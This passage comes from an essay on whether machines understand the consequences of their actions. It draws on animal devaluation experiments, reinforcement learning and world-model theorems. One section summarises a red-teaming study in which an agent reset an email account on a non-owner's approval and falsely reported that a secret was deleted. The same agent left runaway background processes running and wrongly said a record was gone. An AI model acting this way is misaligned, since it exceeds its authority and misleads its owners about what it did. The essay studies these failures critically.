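The planning machine has information about batteries and oil, but doesn't represent why the left button delivers a battery 80% of the time. Suppose the reason is that the hopper behind the button is full 80% of the time and otherwise empty. Filling the hopper before every press would raise the probability to 1, and cutting the button's wire would lower it to 0. The planning machine can't work out either result, because it has only the number 0.8. An engineer could replace that number with the probability that the hopper is full multiplied by the probability that the wire is intact. The machine would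 then represent a little of the mechanism, and each further variable of this kind would deepen its explanation in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense.

Its grasp of stakes is just as thin, because it has no information about what batteries are for.

### When information counts as belief

Many philosophers treat understanding as a kind of knowledge, and most think that knowledge requires true belief. If they are right, a machine's predictions have to be beliefs before they can amount to understanding. Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak have proposed conditions for belief that an animal without language could meet. Dung, who applies them to AI, quotes three:

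- The animal's information is separate enough from its motives to combine with other information and with different motives.
- The information has some structure, typically with parts that represent objects, properties or substances.
- The animal is sensitive to new information, groups it with what it already has about the same thing, and revises its information in the light of new evidence.

Ruhr University Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020) describes birds that hide both worms and peanuts. They prefer worms and look for those first if they get hungry within a few hours. After the worms have had time to go bad, they look for the peanuts instead. If a rival watched them hide the food, they come back later and hide it again. The birds therefore use the same information about where the food is for two purposes, eating it and keeping it from thieves. Starzak and Newen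 think this flexibility distinguishes a belief from a state that triggers one particular reaction.

Neither machine has beliefs by this standard. The habit machine revises its stored values with experience, but those values combine information and motive. The planning machine keeps the two separate but never revises its information.

A machine that counted its presses and the batteries they delivered would do better. After 80 batteries in 100 presses, it would estimate the probability that a press delivers a battery at 0.8. If the next 100 presses delivered only 40, it would have 120 batteries in 200 presses and lower its estimate to 0.6. It could then combine that estimate with what a battery was worth at the time. Dung thinks that some present or near-future reinforcement learning systems that use a world model might meet all of Newen and Starzak's conditions.

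### The Chinese room

In 1980, John Searle published a thought experiment that challenges every account of understanding based on abilities. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room. People outside pass in Chinese messages, and the person follows a book of instructions to work out which characters to pass back. The replies convince the people outside that they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but the person in the room doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer does only what this person does, so running a program can never be enough for understanding.

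The same room could control the two-button robot. The person inside would receive messages in Chinese describing what the panel had delivered, follow instructions that included a way to predict what each button would deliver next, and pass back characters that moved the robot's arm. After every swap, the robot would switch to the button that now delivered batteries, but the person would never find out that there were any batteries.

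According to the *systems reply*, the person is only one part of the system, and the whole system, including the book and any notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the book and do all the work in their head. The whole system would then be inside the person, who still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that a person must understand anything that a system inside their head understands, which defenders of the systems reply deny. A person who had memorised the book would have two unconnected sets of abilities. They could say in Chinese what the left button does but could not answer the same question in English. Delarivière would count something as a subject with understanding if treating it as having its own beliefs and aims explains what it does. The Chinese-speaking part of this person might well meet that condition.

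The *robot reply* is the proposal to put the computer inside a robot with cameras and arms, so that its symbols connect to things in the world. Searle answered that we could put the room inside the robot. Some of the characters would come from a camera and others would drive motors, but the person handling them wouldn't know that. He also pointed out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that running a program isn't enough by itself.

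Despite this concession, the robot reply may still be right about where meaning comes from. Chen and colleagues discuss an image classifier that labels some pictures "class 949". The label refers to strawberries because people trained the classifier on pictures of them. Such a history could determine a symbol's meaning even if whoever handles the symbol does not know it.

The Chinese room does not help distinguish one machine from another, because the person inside is equally ignorant whether the book is an enormous table of replies or a compact set of rules for predicting what the buttons do. That difference is most of what we want to know about a robot. Searle's argument is most convincing if understanding requires conscious experience. Chen and colleagues treat experience as an extra requirement that can be added to any account, and note that there is no widely accepted way to measure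 it. Someone who adds that requirement can still use the five conditions to find out how much foresight a machine's behaviour shows.

### The dispute over language models

Language models can answer what-if questions in words, so they seem like good candidates for meeting the requirements of prediction, alternatives and mechanism. One objection is that we can't infer understanding from a model's answers as we could from a person's. Chen and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which scored in the top 10% on the US bar exam. A high score is good evidence that a law student understands the law, because students who do well can usually apply what they know to new cases, but the exam may not measure that ability in a model. Success on unfamiliar cases would answer the objection, whereas a higher exam score would not.

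Evidence from inside models is mixed. Chen and colleagues cite a model trained on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, from which researchers recovered the state of the board. They also cite a model trained on taxi routes that predicted routes well without the right mechanism, since its implied map contained streets that couldn't exist. A theorem also establishes that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, but a world model alone doesn't settle the questions of stakes and use.

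People also dispute whether a model's words connect to the world at all. Some critics say that this connection requires a body with senses, or an intention to communicate. Defenders reply that the people who wrote the training text had seen the things they described, such as strawberries, and that the model inherits the connection from them. The critics' point seems weaker when applied to an agent's own actions. Even without a body, an agent that runs a command and reads the result is in direct contact with the files it changes.

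Bielecka and Bielecki argue that current vision-language models mostly find statistical correlations, and they doubt that these models can form their own concepts. They also say that even robots that learn what objects can be used for often have no clear way to check their internal models against results. A coding agent that changes a program and then runs its tests does make such a check, though it may not check the right thing or act on what it finds.

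### Agents that were wrong about what they had done

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents their own email accounts, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on a computer. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. Three of the most informative cases involve an agent called Ash, which ran on the language model Kimi K2.5.

In the first case, a researcher who was not Ash's owner emailed it a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret. Later she asked it to delete the email, but Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it offered to reset the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option, and did so after she approved twice. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. The reset had wiped only the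 email set-up on Ash's own machine, which left Ash without access to its mail.

Ash misunderstood the mechanism, and its prediction was wrong because resetting a local program doesn't affect the provider's copy. It registered that the reset was drastic but accepted approval from someone who didn't own the account, so it recognized only part of what was at stake. Shapira and colleagues compare the incident to the *frame problem*, the old difficulty of getting a program to work out what an action will and won't change. They point out that Ash could simply have asked the researcher to change her password.

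In the second case, a researcher asked Ash to keep checking a file and to record the time of each check in the same file. Ash started two background programs that would run forever, announced "Setup Complete!" and moved on. The researcher then asked what would happen with ten such files. Ash correctly predicted that the programs would waste resources, interfere with one another's files and be hard to stop. But it left the two programs running and offered to build a version that could handle more files. Ash failed to use its prediction, and an examiner who asked only what-if questions would have missed that failure.

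The third case began when a researcher complained that Ash had published names without permission. Ash removed the names from its memory files and said that "the record is gone". A second researcher discovered that the names were still in the text of its current session. Ash then accurately explained the difference between its stored memory and its current session, so it seems to have had the information it needed but not to have used it when it said the record was gone. Ash also announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, and then replied to the next person who wrote. It had no way to block messages, so this was a failure to predict its own behaviour.

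People started most of the agents' actions in this study. Ash chose on its own how to carry out a request, but seldom decided on its own to begin. The researchers were also trying to cause failures, so the cases show that such failures happen, but not how often. The false report about the email doesn't show whether Ash lacked the information about the provider's copy or had it and didn't use it. Asking Ash beforehand what a local reset would do to that copy would have helped to tell the two apart.

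Shapira and colleagues describe the overall problem using a scale of autonomy from level 0 to level 5. The agents took actions suited to level 4, such as installing software and rewriting their own instructions, but had a level 2 understanding. At level 3, an agent notices when a task is beyond its competence and hands control to a person. In the email case, that would have meant asking the owner before resetting the account.

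## Testing whether an action depends on the value of its outcome

Ash's correct answer about its background programs did not indicate that it would leave them running. Psychologists who study animals can't question their subjects, so they change how much an animal values an outcome and watch whether it still works for that outcome.

### Two criteria for intentional action

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food seems to want the food and to know that pressing produces it. In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued that an action counts as intentional only if experiments provide evidence of both the desire and the knowledge. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, describes these requirements as a *belief criterion* (the animal shows that it knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome) and a *desire criterion* (it shows that it wants the outcome in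 some way). An experimenter can test for the belief by changing what the action does, and for the desire by changing the outcome's value.

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that failed the test for belief. It had learned that a small visual signal came before food, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then made each peck cancel the food. The pecking died away because the signal no longer came before food. But once the bird stopped pecking, food followed the signal again, and the bird went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

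Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had objected that an animal in this position might keep believing that its approach works, because it still sometimes gets food. The cycle counts against that explanation, because the pigeon got its food on the trials when it held back, and those successes led it to peck again.

### Making the food worthless

Christopher Adams and Dickinson developed the standard test for desire, *outcome devaluation*, in 1981. According to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), hungry rats first learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then made one group, the paired group, ill by injecting them with lithium chloride after they ate pellets. The unpaired group got the pellets and the illness at separate times. After several rounds, the paired group ate fewer pellets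 than the unpaired group. When the experimenters gave both groups the lever again, but pressing it no longer delivered anything, the paired group pressed less.

Pressing the lever had never made these rats ill. To press it less, they had to combine two things they had learned separately: that the lever produced pellets and that pellets were now bad. Abel and Ho think combining a goal with new knowledge in this way is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour.

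The result depends on how much training the rats have had. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits Adams with discovering that extensively trained rats keep pressing for food they no longer want. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual explanation, which is that repetition strengthens a direct link between the surroundings and the response until the surroundings alone can trigger it.

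Long training doesn't always have this effect. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, tested rats at several points between 2 days and about a month of training, and found them sensitive to devaluation in the middle of that period but not at the beginning or end. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less for it after drinking some.

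The effect is even harder to find in people. In one of de Wit and colleagues' experiments, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid a mild electric shock to the wrist. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the students that it would receive no more shocks. Students with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing the useless pedal. Four further experiments, two of them attempts to repeat the only published success in humans, also failed to produce habits through long training. The amount of practice therefore doesn't reliably show whether an action has become a habit.

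### Stored values and predicted outcomes

Reinforcement learning has close equivalents of both kinds of control. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) equates habitual control with *model-free* learning, which stores values for actions, and goal-directed control with *model-based* learning, which predicts their consequences. For a single choice, a model-free learner uses the rule

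new Q(a) = Q(a) + α × (r − Q(a))

where Q(a) is the stored value of action a, r is the payoff just received and α is the *learning rate*, the fraction of the gap that one experience closes. A model-based learner calculates

V(a) = Σ p(o|a) × u(o)

where p(o|a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome o, taken from the transition function, and u(o) is what that outcome is worth now. If an outcome loses its worth, u(o) changes and so does V(a). Q(a) doesn't contain u(o), so it stays the same until the learner tries the action again.

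Suppose the two-button robot's owner connects it to the mains, which makes batteries worthless. The planning machine now calculates 0.8 × 0 = 0 for the left button and still 0.5 × 6 = 3 for the right, so it presses right at once. The habit machine starts with its stored values of 8 and 3. With a learning rate of 0.5, each worthless battery or empty delivery halves the left button's stored value.

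| Press | Stored value of left before the press | Habit machine | Planning machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Left | Right |
| 2 | 4 | Left | Right |
| 3 | 2 | Right | Right |

The habit machine would press left ten times before changing if it used the slower learning rate of 0.1 from its original practice.

The two machines behave alike from the third press in the table onward. An experimenter who started watching only after both had collected worthless batteries for a while would conclude that both were sensitive to the outcome's value. Shea (2008) explains that the habit system needs considerable experience of failure before it adjusts, so the sign of goal-directed control is an immediate change in behavior. The experimenter therefore has to test the system before it can learn that the old action now leads to something worthless.

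The lever in the rat experiment delivered nothing during the test because a rat that received bad pellets for pressing could have learned to stop by habit alone. Getting no pellets can also teach a rat to stop, but this affected both groups equally, so it couldn't explain why the paired group pressed less.

### When the test gives the wrong answer

A system may fail a devaluation test because it hasn't learned that the outcome has lost its value. If the planning machine still has a 10 stored for batteries, it will keep pressing left. Similarly, in several experiments by Bernard Balleine and Dickinson, a single bout of illness after drinking sugar water reduced lever pressing only in rats that had since tasted the sugar water again. Tasting it away from the lever doesn't invalidate the test, because the rat learns nothing new about what pressing does.

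When hungry rats are made thirsty instead, their pressing for sugar water changes only if they have previously tried both sugar water and food pellets while thirsty. They need that experience to learn what each is worth to them when they are thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson point out that an experimenter who tested rats without it could easily see no change and wrongly conclude that their pressing wasn't intentional.

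Passing the test can also be misleading. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and press a lever in a set order to get sugar water. Half had to pull first and half had to press first. The experimenters injected the rats with lithium chloride either straight after they drank the sugar water or six hours later, which was too late to put the rats off the sugar water. The next day, rats injected straight away performed the second action less than the other rats, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, letting rats taste the sugar water again reduced only the first action.

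Balleine and colleagues think that a *Pavlovian* process, in which signals of a reward attract or repel an animal whatever its actions achieve, influences the action nearest the reward. The pigeon's pecking was Pavlovian. An action can therefore fade when its outcome loses value even if the animal has no information about what the action does. To rule this out, an experimenter also has to change the action's effects.

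### A system can pass one test and fail the other

*The three principles of action* describes such a change in a *contingency* test, where pressing the lever starts to prevent food from being delivered. A rat under goal-directed control should stop pressing, while a rat acting from habit should keep pressing. A habit can still adapt with practice, which is how the habit machine eventually passed the swapped-buttons test.

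Some systems pass a devaluation test immediately but fail when the effects of actions change. Suppose the robot must choose between a left corridor, which leads to a red room with a battery dispenser, and a right corridor, which leads to a blue room with an oil dispenser. The dispensers deliver as often as the buttons did. A machine with a *successor representation* stores a summary of where each choice usually leads. For the left corridor, the summary is "the red room, then a battery four times in five". When batteries become worthless, the machine combines this summary with their new value and immediately turns right, as a planning machine would.

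Now suppose batteries are valuable again, and an engineer carries the robot into each room to show it that the dispensers have changed places. Back at the entrance, a planning machine can work out that the left corridor leads to the red room and the red room now supplies oil, so it turns right. The successor machine turns left, because its summary for the left corridor still ends in a battery. It would have to walk down the corridors again to correct that summary.

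People seem to use both methods. *Predictive representations* (2024) reports experiments in which participants adapted both when rewards changed and when the routes to them changed, but did significantly better when only the rewards changed. This could have been because people always plan but learn about routes more slowly than about rewards. To test this, the researchers changed the rewards so that a different choice later in the route became the best one. A pure planner should have found this as easy as any other change in reward, but the participants did significantly worse, as one would expect if they relied partly on stored summaries of where their usual choices led.

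*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) applies a contingency test to AI agents that use software tools. An agent builds up a history of using the tools that work, and then the experimenters change which group of tools is reliable without telling it. How the agents responded was linked to how capable their models were. But an agent can see its tools failing, so one that switches may be learning from those failures, as the habit machine learns from empty deliveries. A stricter test would give the agent information about the change before it tried the old tools again.

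### Whether model-based systems act for reasons

Dung sets out the philosopher Patrick Butlin's argument that model-based systems act for reasons. A model-based system represents the transition function and the values of the states, and uses them to choose its actions. It therefore represents facts that count in favour of its actions, given its goals, and acts on those facts. In Butlin's view, this is what it takes to act for a reason.

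Devaluation tests whether a system meets that condition. The left button usually delivers a battery, which is a reason to press it only as long as batteries are worth having. When batteries become worthless, the planning machine stops pressing left, but the habit machine keeps pressing even though it no longer has that reason to.

A premise of the argument is that the system has goals. Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* discusses the idea that an agent's history can give its activity a purpose, much as evolution gave hearts a function. If training can do the same for a machine, the habit machine may also have a goal without representing the facts that would give it a reason to act.

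Dung objects that Butlin has described only goal-directed control. The human brain's motor system also calculates the possible outcomes of movements, often in ways the person cannot reflect on or consciously experience. If such calculations were enough, the resulting movements might count as intentional actions. Dung thinks that reasons must belong to the system as a whole, which in people often requires the ability to reflect on them. Butlin accepts that philosophers often use "intentional action" in a more demanding sense than his. The disagreement is therefore partly about the word "reason", and the planning machine and the habit machine behave differently whichever sense we choose.

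*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that model-free agents can have intentions of the kind found in *System 1*, psychologists' name for fast and automatic thinking. People often act automatically, and others don't usually deny that they have intentions when they do. The paper also notes that several processes may contribute to a human decision, while a typical reinforcement learning agent just looks up its action. That difference weakens the comparison. A commuter who drives towards her old office by habit can remember that she has changed jobs and turn round, but such an agent has no second process to correct its habits.

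### Telling a language model that an outcome is worthless

Experimenters often devalue an outcome for human participants by telling them that it is no longer worth anything. The same method is easy to use on a language model, but the results are harder to interpret. Suppose a model operates the two-button robot, and its user writes that batteries are now worthless. If the model presses the right button, it has probably connected the left button with batteries, which is some evidence of a belief about what the left button does. The evidence of desire is weaker because, with only two buttons, the message is close to an order to press the right button, and the model may just be following it.

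The model may also be reproducing text from its training. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that this text describes how people behave in psychological experiments, so the model could give the expected response without the process that produces it in people. They mention an earlier study in which GPT-3 showed signs of planning in a choice task written as text. The same doubt applies to that result, since psychologists have published many descriptions of similar tasks.

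Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation experiment that would help with both problems. They are interested in compulsive behaviour. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, tend to keep responding for outcomes after hearing that those outcomes are worthless. One explanation is weak goal-directed control, and another is excessively strong habits. De Wit and colleagues failed to create habits in healthy people, which favours the first explanation.

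In the proposed experiment, an agent earns rewards for responding to cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenters then devalue an outcome, either by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless or by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase. They test the agent without feedback. If it keeps responding for the worthless outcome, the two accounts lead to different predictions.

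| Test | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| Compare brief and long training | Similar failure after both | Failure only after long training |
| Check whether the agent knows which response earns which outcome | Knowledge impaired | Knowledge intact |
| Silence the pathway from cue to response | Failure continues | Agent becomes sensitive to value again |

To check for imitation, the experimenters would also give an untrained copy of the agent a written description of the training history. If this *told copy* behaved like the trained agent, a description alone would be enough to produce the result. If it behaved differently, they would have to show that it could use such a description on another task before drawing any conclusion from the difference.

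The silencing test is the most informative because it changes the network but not its input text. It is also the hardest to carry out, because it needs an agent whose goal-directed and habitual components can be told apart, which current architectures rarely allow. Schulz and Scheuber have not run the experiment.

### What language agents do when the goal changes

The nearest existing evidence comes from experiments that replace an agent's task. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took situations from recorded runs in simulated households, science laboratories and online shops. They replaced the task in each situation with one that made the recorded next action unsuitable, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. For example, if the recorded action was to select a blue product, the new task might be to buy a red one.

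Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on the recorded runs and tested them at intervals over 800 training steps. In most settings, the models repeated the unsuitable action more often as training went on. The problem remained even when they trained a model to restate its task before acting. In one case, the model correctly restated that two phones had to go in a safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

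This closely resembles the behavior of a rat that keeps pressing after long training, but the procedure differs from a devaluation test. The new task was in the prompt, so the models didn't have to combine separate experiences to discover that the old action was now useless. Most of the models had also learned by copying recorded actions instead of earning rewards. But copying can't fully explain the result, because one model that Liu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning also came to repeat the unsuitable action more often.

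They also replaced the task with the meaningless text "xxxx" and allowed the models to ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol still acted in 81.3% of its responses in the household simulation, 36.7% in the science laboratory and 94.6% in the shop. This is weaker evidence of habit, because the situation sometimes suggests a likely goal, such as shelving a book when holding one beside a shelf. The phone in the drawer is stronger evidence, because the model had just stated the correct goal.

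A model may fail in this way even when it has the information it needs. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, studied three language models navigating a small grid with obstacles. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's internal activity, to identify the best next move. In 34% to 58% of the situations they examined, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%.

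Luo and colleagues didn't change the value of any outcome, so their study wasn't a devaluation test either. But it shows why Schulz and Scheuber want to check an agent's knowledge separately from its choices.

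## Recovering a model of consequences from an agent's choices

Under some conditions, an experimenter can work out what an agent has learned about the consequences of its actions just by watching what it chooses. Inferring a goal from behaviour is often ambiguous. The two planning machines, for example, both pressed left although one preferred batteries and the other oil. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead set the agent's goal and infer from its behaviour how its world works. They prove that if an agent succeeds at enough goals that take several steps, its policy contains the information needed to reconstruct the transition function.

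### What the theorem assumes

The environment must have a finite number of states, and its transition probabilities must stay the same over time. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other and must have at least two actions available. It sees the whole state and is deterministic, meaning it always does the same thing given the same goal and history. How the agent was built or trained doesn't matter.

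A simple goal is to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. The experimenter can combine simple goals into a sequence with a fixed order and offer two or more sequences as alternatives. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault.

The *goal depth* n is the number of simple goals in the longest sequence. The *failure rate* δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If the best possible robot would succeed 60% of the time, a robot with a δ of 0.5 must succeed at least 30% of the time.

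Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a particular next state, and P̂ the experimenter's estimate of it. The theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the two-button robot's left button, which delivers a battery with probability 0.8, this gives:

| Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.057 |
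| 101 | 0.5 | 0.08 |

At depth 2, the guarantee is almost useless because it allows any estimate from 0.23 to 1. At depth 101, a perfect robot's choices reveal the probability to within 0.057, and those of a robot that does half as well as possible reveal it to within 0.08. An agent's choices can therefore reveal more when it often fails at long sequences of goals than when it never fails at short ones.

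### Finding the point where the agent switches

Suppose the experimenter wants to know how often the left button delivers a battery. The robot is to press it ten times and can choose between two goals, getting a battery at most k times or more than k times. It shows its choice with an extra press before the ten, left for "at most k" and right for "more than k". The experimenter begins with k = 0 and raises it by one each time.

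| k | Chance of at most k batteries | Chance of more than k | Perfect robot's first press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | Right |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | Right |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | Left |

The robot switches at 8, which gives an estimate of 8/10, or 0.8. This matches the button's true rate exactly only by luck, because the robot would also switch at 8 if the button delivered 75% of the time. More presses give a finer estimate but require a deeper goal. Each press adds two simple goals to the sequence, one for the press and one for its result, and the opening press adds one more, so ten presses make a goal of depth 21 and fifty make one of depth 101. The experimenter only needs to see the opening press each time.

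The switching point is less precise for a less capable robot. With a δ of 0.5, the robot may choose the harder goal if its chance of success is at least half that of the easier goal. At k = 8, it could still try for more than eight batteries, because 0.38 is more than half of 0.62. If it did, it would switch at 9, and the estimate would be 0.9.

Cifuentes (2026) proves in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that simpler goals also work. The experimenter can offer a choice between trying for a run of successes and trying for a run of failures. A perfect robot would rather try for seven batteries in a row (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21) than for a single press without a battery (0.2), but it would prefer the single press to trying for eight batteries in a row (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). Only battery probabilities between about 0.797 and 0.812 fit both choices.

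### Agents that break the assumptions

A real agent may be good at most goals but fail completely at a few. If it always fails at even one goal that it could have achieved, its δ is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues tested their procedure on agents like this in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random actions, and they failed completely at some goals at every level of experience and every depth.

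The procedure still worked well on average. The mean error in the recovered probabilities ranged from 0.171 for the agents with the least experience and goals of depth 10 to 0.031 for those with the most experience and goals of depth 200. Going deeper than 200 made almost no difference, presumably because the procedure had already recovered the agents' own estimates, including their mistakes.

These agents were all model-based, though. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its wandering and planned with them, and the procedure recovered them without access to the estimates. This is good evidence that the procedure can find a model when an agent has one, but it doesn't test whether agents trained without an explicit model have an implicit one, which is the more interesting case.

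In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue against requiring a single failure rate for all goals. They prove that for any failure rate below 1, an imperfect agent that chooses using only the current state and the goal will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. Such an agent may still meet the theorem's conditions up to a limited depth.

One proposal is to certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. A simulated maze with 625 cells had a key and a door at places where the agent had passed, and a pen and paper at places where it had not. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but when it had to write on the paper, it often got stuck in loops. The certification compares the agent's choices with the true probability of each transition, so examiners can't use it to learn about consequences they don't already know.

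Lu and colleagues also prove that a model fitted to behaviour alone can be wrong. If a robot keeps pressing the right-hand button when asked for batteries, it may be bad at getting batteries, or it may be acting sensibly on the false assumption that this button delivers them. For an agent that falls short on a set of goals, one can always construct an imaginary world in which the same behaviour would be competent. Richens and colleagues offer a way to recover an agent's mistaken model with the same procedure, by assuming that the agent does well by that model's standards. But this assumes that the agent has a model, so we can't use it to find out whether the agent has one.

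### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. The guarantee is weaker: with fifty presses and a δ of 0, the largest possible error for the left button is about 0.096, compared with 0.057 for a deterministic robot. The limit on δ is needed because a robot that tossed a coin between the two goals would always do at least half as well as one that picked the easier goal, yet an observer could learn nothing about the button from its choices.

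The theorem also holds when the agent can't see which state it is in, even if every state looks the same to it. This is less impressive than it sounds because the goals in the proof have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually come back to the panel and press left as often as the goal requires. It needs to know the probability only for its opening choice. Cifuentes points out that an agent can achieve one of these goals without knowing that it has, because the goals refer to the real states and not to what the agent observes. If the goals referred only to observations, an agent in a world where everything looked the same could perform perfectly on all of them while knowing nothing about the probabilities. Cifuentes also suspects that penalising slow agents might make the theorem false.

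Both versions of the theorem concern one fixed environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that face several environments and must learn from experience which one they are in. Any information these agents have about their current environment must be in their memory of what has happened so far.

### Agents that care only about the next step

Richens and colleagues' second theorem is about agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. If the goal is to get a battery on the next press, a perfect robot presses left. It would do the same if the left button delivered a battery 10% of the time, as long as the right button was no better. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can narrow down the probabilities from such choices, even perfect ones, because the same choices would also be optimal if both buttons had identical effects, whatever those effects were.

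An agent like this may still have a model. The planning machine stores the probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, but it chooses one press at a time. Suppose its owner keeps the worth of a battery at 10 and raises the worth of oil until the machine switches to the right button. It switches when oil is worth more than 16, so the ratio of the two probabilities must be 1.6. But probabilities of 0.4 and 0.25 have the same ratio, so they would make the machine switch at the same point.

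None of the four machines meets the conditions of the main theorem, because none can take on a goal with several steps. An engineer can look up the planning machine's model, so its failure to meet the conditions isn't evidence that it lacks one.

### From a recovered model to understanding

Bellot and colleagues describe world models as offering a path from pattern recognition to "a more genuine form of understanding". But "world model" is a broad term. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people use it for video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy can be seen as containing a world model implicitly. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that a model exists in the policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan, and that the theorem doesn't support deeper claims about what the agent knows.

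A simple machine shows why this caution is justified. Although the theorem is stated for all goals up to a given depth, its proof uses only a small set of them. For the left button and ten presses, k runs from 0 to 9, so ten goals are enough. A programmer could give the robot a ten-row table and have it press right first if k is 7 or less and left first if k is 8 or 9, then press left ten times in either case. The robot would perform perfectly on all ten goals, and the procedure would return 0.8. The information is in the table, but the robot can't use it for anything else. For example, the table has no entry for a choice between getting seven batteries in a row and getting no battery on a single press.

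An older result, the good regulator theorem of 1970, has a worse problem. People often cite it as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that, under that theorem, a controller that always takes the same action could count as a model. The jammed machine might qualify by that standard, but not by theirs, because it can never achieve a goal that begins with pressing the right button.

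Rare outcomes are another difficulty. Suppose that one press in a thousand jams the panel for an hour. Over fifty presses, the chance of no jam is about 95%, so when k is 0 a perfect robot chooses "at most 0 jams", as it would if the panel never jammed. Any jam probability below about 1.4% produces the same choice, so the procedure estimates it as 0. A perfect robot would not have to choose differently until the goal involved 693 presses, a depth of 1,387. An agent can therefore be excellent at long tasks and have no information about an accident that happens once in a thousand attempts.

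The theorem assumes that the agent can get back to every state, so it doesn't cover permanent accidents, such as deleting the only copy of a file. This excludes many of the outcomes we most want an agent to foresee.

The recovered model also leaves out causes. Suppose a lamp lights up at the same moment as a battery drops. The falling battery may trip the lamp's switch, or the lamp's circuit may release the battery. The transition function is the same in both cases, so a robot could be perfect at every goal without knowing which is true. If somebody unscrewed the bulb, however, the robot would need to know which is true to predict whether the battery would still drop. Richens and Everitt proved earlier that an agent able to adapt to enough changes of this kind in its environment must have learned a causal model. Of the five conditions for understanding an outcome, the recovered probabilities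 therefore bear on prediction and alternatives, but provide little evidence about mechanism and none about stakes.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025) argue in *Beyond World Models* that even a complete model of what leads to what can fail to capture why something happens. They borrow an example from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, one particular domino never falls. A model that tracks every domino predicts this correctly, but it can explain the result only by the fact that the neighbouring dominoes don't fall either, while the better explanation is that 641 is prime.

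One could answer that the model should include "641 is prime" as a state. Gupta and Pruthi reply that if we may add any state whenever a model falls short, no failure could count against the claim that having a world model amounts to understanding. This is a good objection to the general claim, but it is weaker against the theorem, because the experimenter has to fix the list of states before offering the agent any goals.

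### Whether the agent uses the information

The best reply to these doubts is that the recovered information comes entirely from the agent's choices, so it must affect what the agent does. Tree rings, by contrast, contain information about past rainfall that the tree doesn't use. If the left button had delivered a battery only 30% of the time, a competent robot would have switched at 3 instead of 8. The ten-row table would also have to be different, but only because its programmer would have written it differently.

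Like Block's table of replies, a table becomes unrealistically large once the list of goals is long. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. If a system does well at goals chosen after it was finished, the obvious explanation is that it contains an approximation of the transition function. I think this reply succeeds for prediction and alternatives, provided that the goals are new to the agent. It doesn't show that the agent can also use the information for other purposes, such as warning its owner.

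Looking inside an agent can provide more direct evidence. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined an agent that had learned to solve box-pushing puzzles without being given a model to plan with. The researchers found what looked like plans in its internal activity and altered them. The agent then formed worse plans and carried them out, so these representations influenced what it did.

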